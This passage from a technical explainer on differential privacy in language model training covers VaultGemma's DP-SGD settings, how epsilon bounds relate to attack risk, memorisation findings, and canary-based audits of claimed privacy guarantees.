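Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how ε follows from the training settings. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch with DP-SGD. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so q is about 1 in 24,500 and each sequence takes part in about four steps.

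If an adversary who saw every step knew which four used the sequence, μ would be √4/0.614, or 3.3, and the membership advantage could reach 90 percentage points. But the adversary doesn't know this, and has to look for a small shift among 100,000 noisy updates. The accountant program therefore calculates the privacy loss of one step, allowing for the large chance that the sequence was not in the batch, and combines 100,000 such steps numerically. At δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, this gives an ε of 2.0.

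The calculation is valid only if the program really samples at random. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that most programs shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size, but report ε as if they had sampled. They prove that for one shuffled pass through the data in M steps, either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or the worst-case membership advantage is close to 50 points or more. For a pass of 24,500 steps, which is what VaultGemma's batch size implies, the threshold is 0.22, and with less noise than that the advantage is at least 46 points. In their experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy substantially. VaultGemma's noise is well above it, and Google used a close approximation to random sampling, padding or trimming each batch to a fixed size.

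### Why accuracy loss has no simple formula

The accuracy that a model loses to DP-SGD has no simple formula, unlike the error of a noisy count, partly because the total noise grows with the number of parameters. Each parameter gets its own random draw, so with d parameters the noise has a typical length of σC√d, where C is the clipping limit. For VaultGemma, that is about 19,400 times the limit. The clipped gradients of 1,024 examples would add up to at most 1,024 times the limit, much less than the noise. In a batch of 518,000, their sum could be up to 27 times as long as the noise, but only if all the gradients pointed the same way.

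*Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2025) bounds a model's error after each step, and the bound includes the same term, the number of parameters times the noise variance. The bound also depends on the shape of the error function, which nobody knows precisely for a large language model.

Clipping also adds bias. Suppose three examples have gradients of +6, −1 and −1 for a single parameter. Their average is +1.3, but after clipping to a limit of 1 the average is −0.3, so the update moves the parameter in the opposite direction. Larger batches average out the noise but don't remove this bias. Clipping most reduces the influence of examples with the largest gradients, which are often unusual ones.

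Developers therefore predict accuracy from experiments. For *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of BERT, an early language model, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. They fitted a function that predicts the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts missing words, from three quantities:

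- the number of parameters
- the number of training steps
- the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise in the average gradient.

With a clipping limit of 1, the noise-batch ratio is σ divided by the batch size, which is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for VaultGemma. The privacy budget affects the predicted loss only through this ratio. A developer chooses ε and δ, lists the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that fit its compute budget, and uses a privacy accountant to calculate the noise for each one. It then trains a model with the combination that has the lowest predicted loss.

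For the same computing budget, the best private models are much smaller than ordinary ones. McKenna and colleagues find that the best size for a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations is about 100 million parameters with DP and 10 billion without. For ε between 1 and 10, a good private model usually processes 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of 20. VaultGemma's settings come to about 53,000.

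Extra computing power eventually stops helping unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss levels off at around 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take data from a billion people and an ε of about 10. VaultGemma could use an ε of 2 because its privacy unit is a sequence rather than a person, and it had nearly 13 billion sequences.

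Google refined these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, and the final loss was within 1% of the prediction. But the laws predict loss rather than performance on a task, and McKenna and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work, so the chatbot's developer would have to measure the accuracy loss by training and testing its own model.

### What VaultGemma's guarantee means

At ε = 2.0, an adversary who wants to know whether a particular sequence was in the training data has a worst-case guessing advantage A of 46 points and a membership advantage of at most 76 points. Google defines neighbouring datasets as differing in whether one sequence is present or blank. For an adversary who knows that the sequence was in the data and wants to learn a name in it, ε therefore doubles to 4 and A can reach 76 points.

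These figures use only the published pair, which overstates the risk. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives a much lower limit from the training settings. With T steps,

membership advantage ≤ q·√(T·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2)

For VaultGemma this is about 0.033, or 3 percentage points per sequence.

This protection greatly reduces accuracy. The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without DP, and with GPT-2 from 2019. The table gives four of the seven test results, in per cent.

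| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma and GPT-2 each lead on three of the six tests with results for both. DP probably doesn't explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 belongs to a newer generation, while VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and most of its design. The gap is widest in general knowledge, which would make sense if a fact that appears in only one training sequence leaves almost no trace in the model.

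VaultGemma still seems to be the largest language model trained from scratch with DP. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) calls it the first with a billion parameters, and researchers were still using it in September 2026, for *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

### Text that appears in many sequences

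Google tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. Google counted exact copies and near copies, in which up to 10% of the text differed. It found neither kind, although all the Gemma models trained without DP had produced some.

A sample drawn evenly from a huge dataset consists mostly of text that appears once, which models rarely memorise. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) instead uses 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Each passage's first 50 tokens have only one continuation in the Pile, and the paper excludes continuations that merely repeat a few words.

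| Model | Exact copies | Copies with less than 10% different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, the share of exact copies rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B. When the models had to produce 75 tokens instead of 50, the shares were 4.3% and 7.8%.

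Some of these completions may be predictable rather than memorised, but one was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random, so the model must have learned it from its training data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DP, because Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma and Llama was trained on different data. Google hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't check how often each passage appears in it.

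Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts, such as the start of a sentence giving someone's phone number. Two answers contained details that matched a real person's public information. The researchers do not treat these matches as evidence of memorisation, which they could not confirm without the training data.

None of this violates Google's guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. In their announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. Google created some of this repetition when it prepared the data. It sampled certain documents up to seven times, treated each copy as a separate unit, and split long documents across several sequences.

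Group privacy shows how quickly repetition weakens the guarantee. The last column is the 3.3-point limit from the training settings multiplied by the number of sequences.

| Sequences with the same text | ε | Worst-case A | Membership advantage, from the pair | Membership advantage, from the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.998 | 0.99999 | 0.23 |
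| 13 | 26 | no limit | no limit | 0.43 |
| 31 | 62 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

For information that appears in 13 sequences, δ exceeds 1, so the published ε and δ no longer limit what an attacker could learn. VaultGemma's guarantee therefore gives no protection to a person's address that appears on 50 web pages.

If the chatbot's developer protected whole users instead, the bound would hold however often Anna mentioned her diagnosis. But the developer has only 100,000 users. Suppose it trains for 100 steps, uses everyone's data in each step and clips each user's combined gradient. To reach μ = 1, which limits the membership advantage to 38 points, it needs a noise multiplier of 10. The noise-batch ratio is then 10⁻⁴, more than 80 times VaultGemma's. With a billion parameters, the noise would be about three times as long as the longest possible average gradient. If the developer fine-tuned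 only a million added parameters, the noise would be a tenth as long as the longest possible average gradient.

### Seeing every step or only the final model

The accounting for DP-SGD assumes that the adversary sees the model after every step. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) notes that the bounds are tight for such an adversary, but that developers rarely need to reveal the intermediate models. Someone who downloads VaultGemma, for example, sees only the final model.

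For simple models, hiding the earlier training steps can greatly improve the privacy guarantee. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) cites proofs that the privacy loss may level off instead of growing with every step. The early proofs require a convex loss function, which has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in, and neural networks don't meet this condition. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a non-convex loss function for which the final model reveals as much as the whole series of models produced during training, so no general proof can give every neural network a smaller ε just because the steps are hidden. A better bound is still possible for the loss functions developers use in practice.

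An adversary may see even less if the model is a commercial chatbot, because users see its answers but not its parameters. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that DP-SGD then burdens developers with protecting against access that nobody has. The DP-SGD bound still holds, because the answers are post-processing of the trained parameters, but it is likely to overstate the risk and doesn't show by how much.

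### Why attacks fall short of a nearly empty bound

At ε = 8, the worst-case A is 96 points and the membership advantage can reach 99.9 points. Even if the training run has a Gaussian trade-off curve, the membership advantage can be 60 points at δ = 10⁻⁵. Yet *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which the best reconstruction attacks failed at values of ε from 100 to 1 billion.

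One explanation is that the attacker's chance of guessing the secret is very low to begin with. Under a pure guarantee of ε = 8, the chance of guessing a random nine-digit number can rise from 1 in a billion to at most 3 in a million. The bound is therefore very strong for this secret, even though it barely limits how well an attacker can guess whether a record was in the training data.

Many real secrets are easier to guess. Swanberg and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the baseline and certainty an attack could close for three kinds of secret. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this share was negligible for random nine-digit numbers but could be almost 100% for the most common nine-digit passwords. To keep the share below 5% for every secret of a given kind, they needed an ε of 17.8 for random numbers, 2.37 for names in company emails and 0.25 for passwords. A developer who tests a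 model only with random canaries could conclude that ε = 10 is safe, even though the bound offers almost no protection for a password like 123456789.

Attackers also use less information than the bound assumes they have. Swanberg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 100 secrets, each with ten possible values. They compared an attack that used only the finished model with an idealised attack on Gaussian noise that made the best possible use of each noisy record. At ε = 10, the attack on the model did much worse, probably because it missed secrets that the model had learned early and later forgotten.

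The bound must also hold for the worst possible record, one whose clipped gradient has the maximum length and is easy to tell apart from the others. A typical record has less influence and so leaks less. A developer could calibrate the noise to typical records, but *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) objects that this protects people unequally. The chatbot's developer would give the least protection to patients with unusual illnesses.

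### Bounds for a weaker adversary

Some researchers prove separate bounds for adversaries who know less. *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model* (Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues, 2023) considers an adversary who knows the other records but not the target's. Such an adversary could be someone who receives a hospital's model but has no access to its data.

Such an adversary can't predict how the target's record would change the result. Suppose a published figure has μ = 0.5, like the noisy antidepressant count, but the record could move it either up or down. At a 10% false positive rate, an adversary who has the record detects it 22% of the time, while one who doesn't must look for a shift in both directions and detects it only 14% of the time, not much better than chance. With many parameters, the shift could be in many more directions, and *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing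 Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) reports that detection became considerably harder in its experiments.

A developer who relies on such a bound can add less noise and get a more accurate model. But the bound is not a DP guarantee, and it can fail if the adversary learns more. If Anna's former partner has copied her conversations from her phone, the 22% applies instead of the 14%, and the developer can't know this.

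Kaissis and colleagues suggest a privacy certificate that gives both the worst-case risk and the risk from a weaker, more realistic adversary. Swanberg and colleagues warn that bounds like theirs could create false confidence if developers use them to justify weaker protection. If the developer publishes both figures but sets the noise by the weaker adversary, patients can rely only on the worst-case figure once someone obtains their records.

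### Public pretraining and private tuning

The chatbot's developer starts with an existing model and uses DP-SGD only when training it further on the users' conversations. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents this use of DP-SGD with the software that trained VaultGemma. The developer's ε covers only the conversations, not what the original model had already memorised. VaultGemma's technical report warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

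Public pretraining can also make private training look more effective than it is. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, note that researchers often pretrain on one set of everyday photos and treat a similar set as private. The results may not carry over to medical images, which look quite different. The paper proposes standard tests on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and recommends also reporting how well the pretrained model does without any private data, which gives an ε of 0 for the private records. The chatbot's developer can avoid using the conversations at all if the original model turns out to answer patients' questions almost as well as the fine-tuned one.

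Choosing the training settings can use up privacy budget too. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model ten times on the same conversations with different settings, each time at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and releases the best version. If each run has a Gaussian curve with μ = 1.67, the ten together have μ = 5.3, which raises the limit on membership advantage from 60 to 99 points. This total would be exact if the developer released all ten models. Releasing only the best one may reveal much less, but the developer can't report ε = 8, because the private data influenced the choice of model. The developer could instead use public medical conversations to choose the settings.

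VaultGemma's ε covers only its final training run. If Google's smaller experiments used the same data to choose the settings, a complete privacy accounting would include those experiments, although a few settings chosen using trillions of tokens probably reveal very little about any one sequence. The ε also doesn't cover the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which Google built without DP.

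### Models trained without DP

A model trained without DP has no ε to derive a bound from. If the developer fixes the starting point and the order of the examples, training always produces the same parameters. A strong adversary could then train one model with Anna's conversations and one without them, and see which one matches the released model. Most training runs have some randomness, but nobody has shown that it hides individual records.

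For models trained without DP, researchers can only measure how well particular attacks do. In Diwan and colleagues' test, the three models without DP copied between 10.7% and 13.6% of the passages exactly. Google reports that changes in design and training have reduced memorisation from one Gemma generation to the next. Neither result is an upper bound on what a better attack could extract. Google's sampling method found no memorisation in VaultGemma, but it missed the repeated passages, and it could also miss them in a model without DP.

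Developers also publish statistics about a model, such as its average loss on a set of texts. If the chatbot's developer trained the model with DP, calculating its loss on public text is post-processing and uses no extra budget. Calculating its loss on the users' conversations uses some, because the developer goes back to the private data. Mokhtari and colleagues likewise count accuracy calculations among the queries that private training has to protect. The extra budget is small. If the developer caps each user's loss at 10 and averages over 100,000 users, one user can change the average by at most 0.0001, so noise with an average size of 0.001 gives an ε of 0.1, which the developer adds to the ε of the training.

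The same calculation fails when the developer trained the model without DP, even if it keeps the model secret and publishes only the average loss. Removing Anna's conversations from the training data changes the model, which can change the loss for every other user, just as one account could change all of a fraud detector's predictions. The average could in principle move by the full 10 points, and noise large enough to hide that would make the figure useless. The developer could instead measure the loss on users whose conversations it left out of training. A noisy average then has a finite ε for those users, but not for the users in the training data.

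## Testing a claimed epsilon by attack

Suppose the chatbot's developer reports that it fine-tuned its model with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per conversation. That claim is right only if the program clipped every gradient, added enough noise and sampled the batches in the way the privacy calculation assumes. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a model that works well but leaks far more than ε = 8 allows. An audit looks for such mistakes by attacking the model and checking whether the attack succeeds more often than the claimed ε permits.

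### Planting canaries

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), which audits DP software libraries, describes the general procedure. The auditor writes a canary, here an invented conversation, and flips a coin to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores the model for signs that it was trained on the canary and guesses "present" if the score passes a threshold. The auditor repeats this many times to estimate the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR).

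The DP inequality holds for every possible event, including the event that the attack answers "present". Therefore TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also applies the inequality to the answer "absent", which gives the same formula with the true and false negative rates. The auditor reports the larger of the two results.

Because the measured rates depend partly on chance, the auditor puts a lower confidence bound on the TPR and an upper one on the FPR, usually with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any number of independent trials. Suppose the attack flags 300 of 1,000 inserted canaries and 50 of 1,000 held-out ones. The raw rates give ε = ln 6, or about 1.8. With a 95% bound on each rate, the TPR is at least 27.6% and the FPR at most 6.3%, so the empirical epsilon is about 1.5.

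Confidence bounds lower the estimated ε much more when the counts are small. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) shows that 11 true positives and one false positive give an estimated ε of 2.4, but the confidence bounds reduce it to zero.

### Why a perfect attack measures only 5.8

If the attack classifies all 2,000 canaries correctly, the true error rate in each group of 1,000 could still be as high as 0.3%. The TPR could then be as low as 99.7% and the FPR as high as 0.3%, so the empirical epsilon is ln(0.997/0.003), or 5.8. It falls to 5.6 if the auditor wants 95% confidence that both bounds hold.

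This audit therefore could not disprove a claim of ε = 8, even if the developer had added no noise. With n canaries in each group, the highest lower bound on ε that the audit can establish is about ln(n/3), so raising it by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many canaries. Reaching 8 takes about 8,900 canaries in each group, and reaching 10 takes about 66,000.

Auditors can raise the ceiling by assuming that the trade-off curve is Gaussian. One point on the curve then determines all of it:

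μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

The table uses the same 95% bounds as before and assumes that every guess is correct.

| Canaries in each group | Highest ε from the two rates | Highest μ | ε implied by that μ at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 23 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 52 |

The fit also helps with imperfect attacks. For the attack that flagged 300 and 50 canaries, μ is at least 0.94, which corresponds to an ε of 4.1 instead of 1.5.

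Mitchell and colleagues use a version that adds half a count to each tally, so that a perfect attack gives a finite μ. With 3,000 canaries in each group, the highest μ it can give is 7.17. The resulting μ is an estimate rather than a lower bound, and they calculate its confidence interval separately.

For Gaussian noise, ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ depends on outputs too rare to show up among 1,000 canaries. An auditor who uses the fitted curve has to extrapolate to them from common outputs, and the result can be badly wrong. In the coin-flip survey, an attack that takes every answer as true has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%. A Gaussian fit to those rates gives μ = 1.35 and an ε of 6.2. The survey's true ε is 1.1, so an auditor who relied on the fit would wrongly accuse an honest publisher of understating it.

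DP-SGD is much closer to Gaussian than the survey is. But Modi and colleagues prove that random batches and hiding the intermediate steps can each make the curve non-Gaussian. They therefore treat the Gaussian fit as a heuristic unless the auditor can justify it for the specific algorithm.

### From many training runs to one

The first audits of DP-SGD trained a new model for every coin flip, and some needed thousands of models. Modi and colleagues still train 400 models per audit, 200 with the canary and 200 without. These are small models for images and shopping records, but one audit still used 5 to 20 GPUs for 5 to 30 hours. Few developers could afford to fine-tune a large language model 400 times.

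In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed testing many canaries in a single run. The auditor inserts a random half of the canaries, guesses which were inserted, and may abstain on doubtful cases (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, 2025). All the guesses come from the same model, so they may not be independent, and the Clopper–Pearson method may not be valid. The 5.8 above assumes independence.

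Steinke and colleagues' method avoids this assumption. A pure guarantee protects each canary even from someone who knows which of the others were included, so each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If the auditor gets 800 of 1,000 guesses right, ε must be at least 1.25, at 95% confidence.

When δ is above zero, the method needs a correction that grows with the number of canaries. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a version of the coin-flip survey with δ = 0.01 and got no meaningful result with more than 100 canaries. Even with a tiny δ, the method understates the ε of Gaussian noise.

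Later methods extract more from the same run:

- Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2024) put the canaries in pairs, insert one of each pair, and compare the number of correct guesses with a full trade-off curve.
- Xiang and colleagues take into account that an auditor who reports only the most confident guesses should be right more often. In their tests on Gaussian noise, the measured ε came close to the true one once there were enough canaries.
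- Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the scores themselves instead of turning them into yes/no guesses.

Agrawal and colleagues' auditor sees the noisy gradient at every training step. For each canary, the auditor measures how far each gradient points in the canary's direction and adds up the results to get a score. Scores for absent canaries follow a normal distribution around zero, and scores for inserted ones follow a similar distribution with a higher mean. In their experiment, each canary had an 8.19% chance of entering each of 2,500 batches, and the noise multiplier was 2.62. The expected distance between the two means is therefore 0.0819 × √2,500/2.62, or 1.56 standard deviations. The auditor estimates both distributions, allows for sampling error and converts the result to ε.

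### How far measured values fall short

Agrawal et al. and Boglioni et al. audited the same type of image classifier, trained on the same public photos (CIFAR-10) with a claimed ε of 8. Agrawal et al. could see every training step, while Boglioni et al. could see only the final model.

| Method | What the auditor sees | Canaries | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Every step | 5,000 | 6.7 |
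| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Every step | 5,000 | 4.7 |
| Steinke and colleagues | Every step | 5,000 | 3.3 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, optimised canaries | Final model | 1,000 | 0.73 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, random photos | Final model | 1,000 | 0.41 |
| Steinke and colleagues, optimised canaries | Final model | 1,000 | 0.39 |
| Steinke and colleagues, random photos | Final model | 1,000 | 0.29 |

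To optimise the canaries, Boglioni and colleagues repeatedly train a small model without DP on a random half of them. They calculate how each pixel affects the gap between the model's errors on inserted and held-out canaries, then adjust the pixels to widen it. The optimised canaries also work on larger models trained with DP. Across four sets of images, audits using them measured an ε between about 0.4 and 1.5 when the claimed ε was 8. When the claimed ε was 1, they did not consistently outperform ordinary photos.

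*Detectability without Interference* (2026) found a way to design canaries that takes less compute and performs about as well. Its measured values were also close to zero at ε = 1, and they varied a lot between training runs.

The 6.7 confirms that the accounting for DP-SGD is nearly tight for an adversary who sees every training step. The low values for the final model may mean that hiding the steps protects people, or that the attacks are still weak. Some audits of final models have come within about 30% of the claimed ε, but under special conditions, such as starting training from worst-case parameters.

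### When the measured value exceeds the claim

Agrawal and colleagues planted three errors in a training program that claimed ε = 8, modelled on mistakes that developers have really made.

| Error | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
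| Twice as many steps as in the accounting | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate in the accounting | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

A measured ε above 8 is evidence of a bug or a false claim. Agrawal and colleagues' method caught all three errors, the 2024 method caught two, and the 2023 method caught none. An auditor using the 2023 method would have found nothing wrong with a model whose true ε was 22.

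At 95% confidence, up to one correct program in twenty would fail such a test by chance. The error rate can be much higher if the auditor tries many thresholds and reports the one that gives the largest ε. Modi and colleagues note that this is common, although one group that did it called it "technically not valid". Choosing the threshold on one set of models and testing it on another fixes the problem, but often makes the measured ε 3 to 10 times smaller.

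The canary also has to match the privacy unit. If the developer claims ε = 8 per conversation and the auditor inserts each canary ten times, group privacy allows an ε of up to 80, so a measured value of 20 would not contradict the claim. For a guarantee that covers whole users, the canary should be an invented user with a full set of conversations. *Canaries in the Bank* uses user-level canaries.

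### Why a low value proves little

Modi and colleagues changed DP-SGD so that it passes audits more easily. Their version regularly drops the examples with the most extreme gradients, up to about 10% of the training data, and they prove that this leaves the guaranteed ε unchanged. In two of their image experiments, with claimed ε from 2 to 10, the measured ε fell to about zero in almost every case, while accuracy barely changed.

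The canaries in these experiments were blank images, the kind of outlier the filter removes. With the canary removed, Modi and colleagues found no other example as exposed as the canary had been without the filter. They conclude that either the filter reduces leakage or existing audits miss some of it. An auditor who sees only a value near zero cannot tell which is true.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the opposite case by fine-tuning a small language model with so little noise that it had almost no privacy guarantee. Its proven μ was about 13,000, or about 570 under a more realistic assumption about how often training used each example. Every older type of canary still gave an empirical μ below 1.35, and only their new canaries gave a higher value. An auditor using only the older canaries could have reported moderate leakage for this model, even though its guarantee was meaningless.

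### Typical or unusual canaries

Outlier canaries are usually better for testing a claimed ε, because the guarantee has to hold for the most exposed record. Typical canaries show more directly what happens to ordinary users' data.

For language models, an extremely strange canary can be a poor test because the model fails to learn it. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on emails from the energy company Enron. To create canaries that were unusual but still resembled language, they had the original model write similar emails at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its word choices more random. These canaries were easier to detect than real emails or invented personal details. They were also easier to detect than random tokens, except when each canary appeared 30 times.

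The best temperature depended on how much of the model the developer trained. A model with few trainable parameters most easily memorised text close to its usual style, while one with more also memorised less typical text. When Mitchell and colleagues trained all the parameters of a smaller model and repeated each canary ten times, even random tokens gave the highest μ the test could produce.

These canaries contain no private data, so the auditor can read and repeat them freely, but they can make the released model worse. Inserting the 3,000 canaries ten times each replaced 6.4% of the training emails, and inserting many copies of the strangest ones raised the model's error on real emails.

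A canary must also be new to the original model. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits models that receive private examples in their prompts, notes that a canary may have appeared in a model's earlier training data. If so, the attack also flags held-out canaries, which raises the false positive rate.

### Audits that recover an attribute

A membership attack does not show whether someone could extract Anna's phone number from the model. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tests this more directly. Each canary is a text that ends just before an email address or phone number, and the auditor asks the model to supply the missing value. The experiment divides 800 of these values among six levels of repetition, giving 8,450 training examples, and compares the results with those for similar texts kept out of training.

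Mitchell and colleagues give the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and ask for the next 10. They count the inserted canaries it completes and subtract the number of held-out canaries it completes, since some endings are easy to guess. Moderate temperatures worked best for this test, while higher ones were better for detecting membership. The same model can therefore appear safe in one test and leaky in the other when both use one type of canary.

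Random secrets avoid the sample-size ceiling because the auditor knows the chance of a lucky guess without measuring it. Suppose each of 1,000 inserted conversations contains its own random six-digit code, and the model completes 40 of them correctly on the first attempt. The true success rate is then at least 3%, against a baseline of one in a million, so ε is at least ln(0.03/0.000001), or 10.3. If the auditor instead estimated the baseline from 1,000 held-out codes and saw no correct guesses, the lower bound on ε would be only 2.3. However, a model can leak membership without completing a code, and this test would miss that.

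Guerra-Balboa and colleagues used their reconstruction advantage to build an audit for local DP. The audit gave tighter estimates of ε than an earlier tool for every algorithm they tested.

### What an outside auditor needs from the developer

Someone who can only query the finished chatbot can look for memorised text, as Diwan and colleagues did with VaultGemma. Turning the results into an empirical epsilon is much harder. A user may know that their own conversation was in the training data, but has no comparable conversation that was excluded at random. Newer conversations are a poor substitute because they differ in topics and wording, so an attack may detect the date instead of membership. Even if the chatbot completes a random string, this does not disprove a per-sequence epsilon if the auditor cannot know how many sequences contained the string.

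The developer therefore has to cooperate before training starts. In *UniAud* (2025), the auditor never sees the model's parameters or intermediate versions, but does supply the dataset before training. The chatbot's developer could accept a file of canaries from the auditor, who keeps a matching set secret. The developer could instead hold out a random sample of real conversations, but then the auditor would have to read private data.

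The auditor also needs suitable access afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues' membership score is the log probability that the fine-tuned model gives to a canary, minus the log probability that the original model gives to it. A chat window that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities, so an auditor limited to one has to use weaker tests, such as asking for completions. Agrawal and colleagues' test needs far more access. Its canaries are artificial gradients, each confined to one parameter, so the auditor has to change the training program and record every step.

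Even then, a dishonest developer could recognise strange canaries and delete them, or train one model for the audit and release another. Canaries that resemble real conversations are harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting canaries into the training run that produces the released model, and the auditor can later check that they are detectable in the public version.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that a company may have a motive to cheat because DP usually makes a model less useful. It proposes a training procedure that produces a certificate regulators or users can check. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes Confidential-DPproof, which uses a cryptographic proof to let an auditor confirm that the training followed the promised DP procedure without seeing the data or the model. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) gives a method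 of checking that requires less computation than training, but it works only for convex problems, which exclude neural networks.

Such proofs can support the claimed upper limit on leakage, which no attack can do. But they depend on the privacy analysis being correct, so they can miss an error that an attack could reveal. For example, if a program divides by the actual batch size and the analysis ignores the effect, the training can pass the check and still leak more than the certificate states.

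## What a disclosure should state, and what regulators ask

An auditor can test only the claim that a developer actually makes, and "our model has ε = 8" leaves out most of it. According to *DPolicy* (2025), organisations that document their use of DP state at least the neighbour definition, the privacy unit, the parameters, and whether the data holder or each person's device adds the noise. A reader who wants to work out guessing advantage and accuracy loss needs more:

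- The privacy unit determines whose secrets the guarantee covers. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists ε = 2 for Facebook's maps of people's movements, but the unit is one user-day. For someone who appears on 30 days, the total can reach 60.
- The neighbour definition tells the reader whether to double ε for attribute guesses.
- The full trade-off curve, or μ if a Gaussian curve fits, lets the reader calculate the risk from the actual algorithm instead of the worst one that the same ε permits.
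- The description of the adversary should cover what they know and what they can see. A bound for people who see only a chatbot's answers may fail if someone leaks the model's parameters.
- Any stated gain needs its baseline, because a publisher can make the gain look tiny by assuming an ignorant attacker.
- The statement should list every other release from the same data, including exact figures, because noise in one release does not reduce the risk from another.
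- Readers need the accuracy loss in plain numbers, including for the smallest groups, to judge whether noise could explain a difference between two figures.
- With the code and settings, outsiders can repeat the calculation and look for bugs. Publishing the code costs no privacy, because the guarantee already assumes that the adversary knows the algorithm. Only the random numbers behind the noise must stay secret.
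- An audit result should come with the highest value that the audit could have measured, since a weak test also gives a low result.

### The case for reporting μ

Gomez and colleagues propose reporting μ as the main privacy measure for models trained with DP-SGD. They want a measure that consists of one or two numbers, ranks algorithms correctly and describes common algorithms accurately. An (ε, δ) pair meets only the first requirement.

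A regulator who compared only ε would prefer Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ to Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹, even though the second is slightly more private (μ = 1.26 instead of 1.31). Such mismatches are likely because developers usually choose a smaller δ for a larger dataset, which raises ε even if the noise stays the same.

One objection is that μ, like ε, needs a second number, in this case to show how well the Gaussian curve fits. Gomez and colleagues reply that readers can compare any two values of μ, however good the fit, but can compare two values of ε only if δ is the same.

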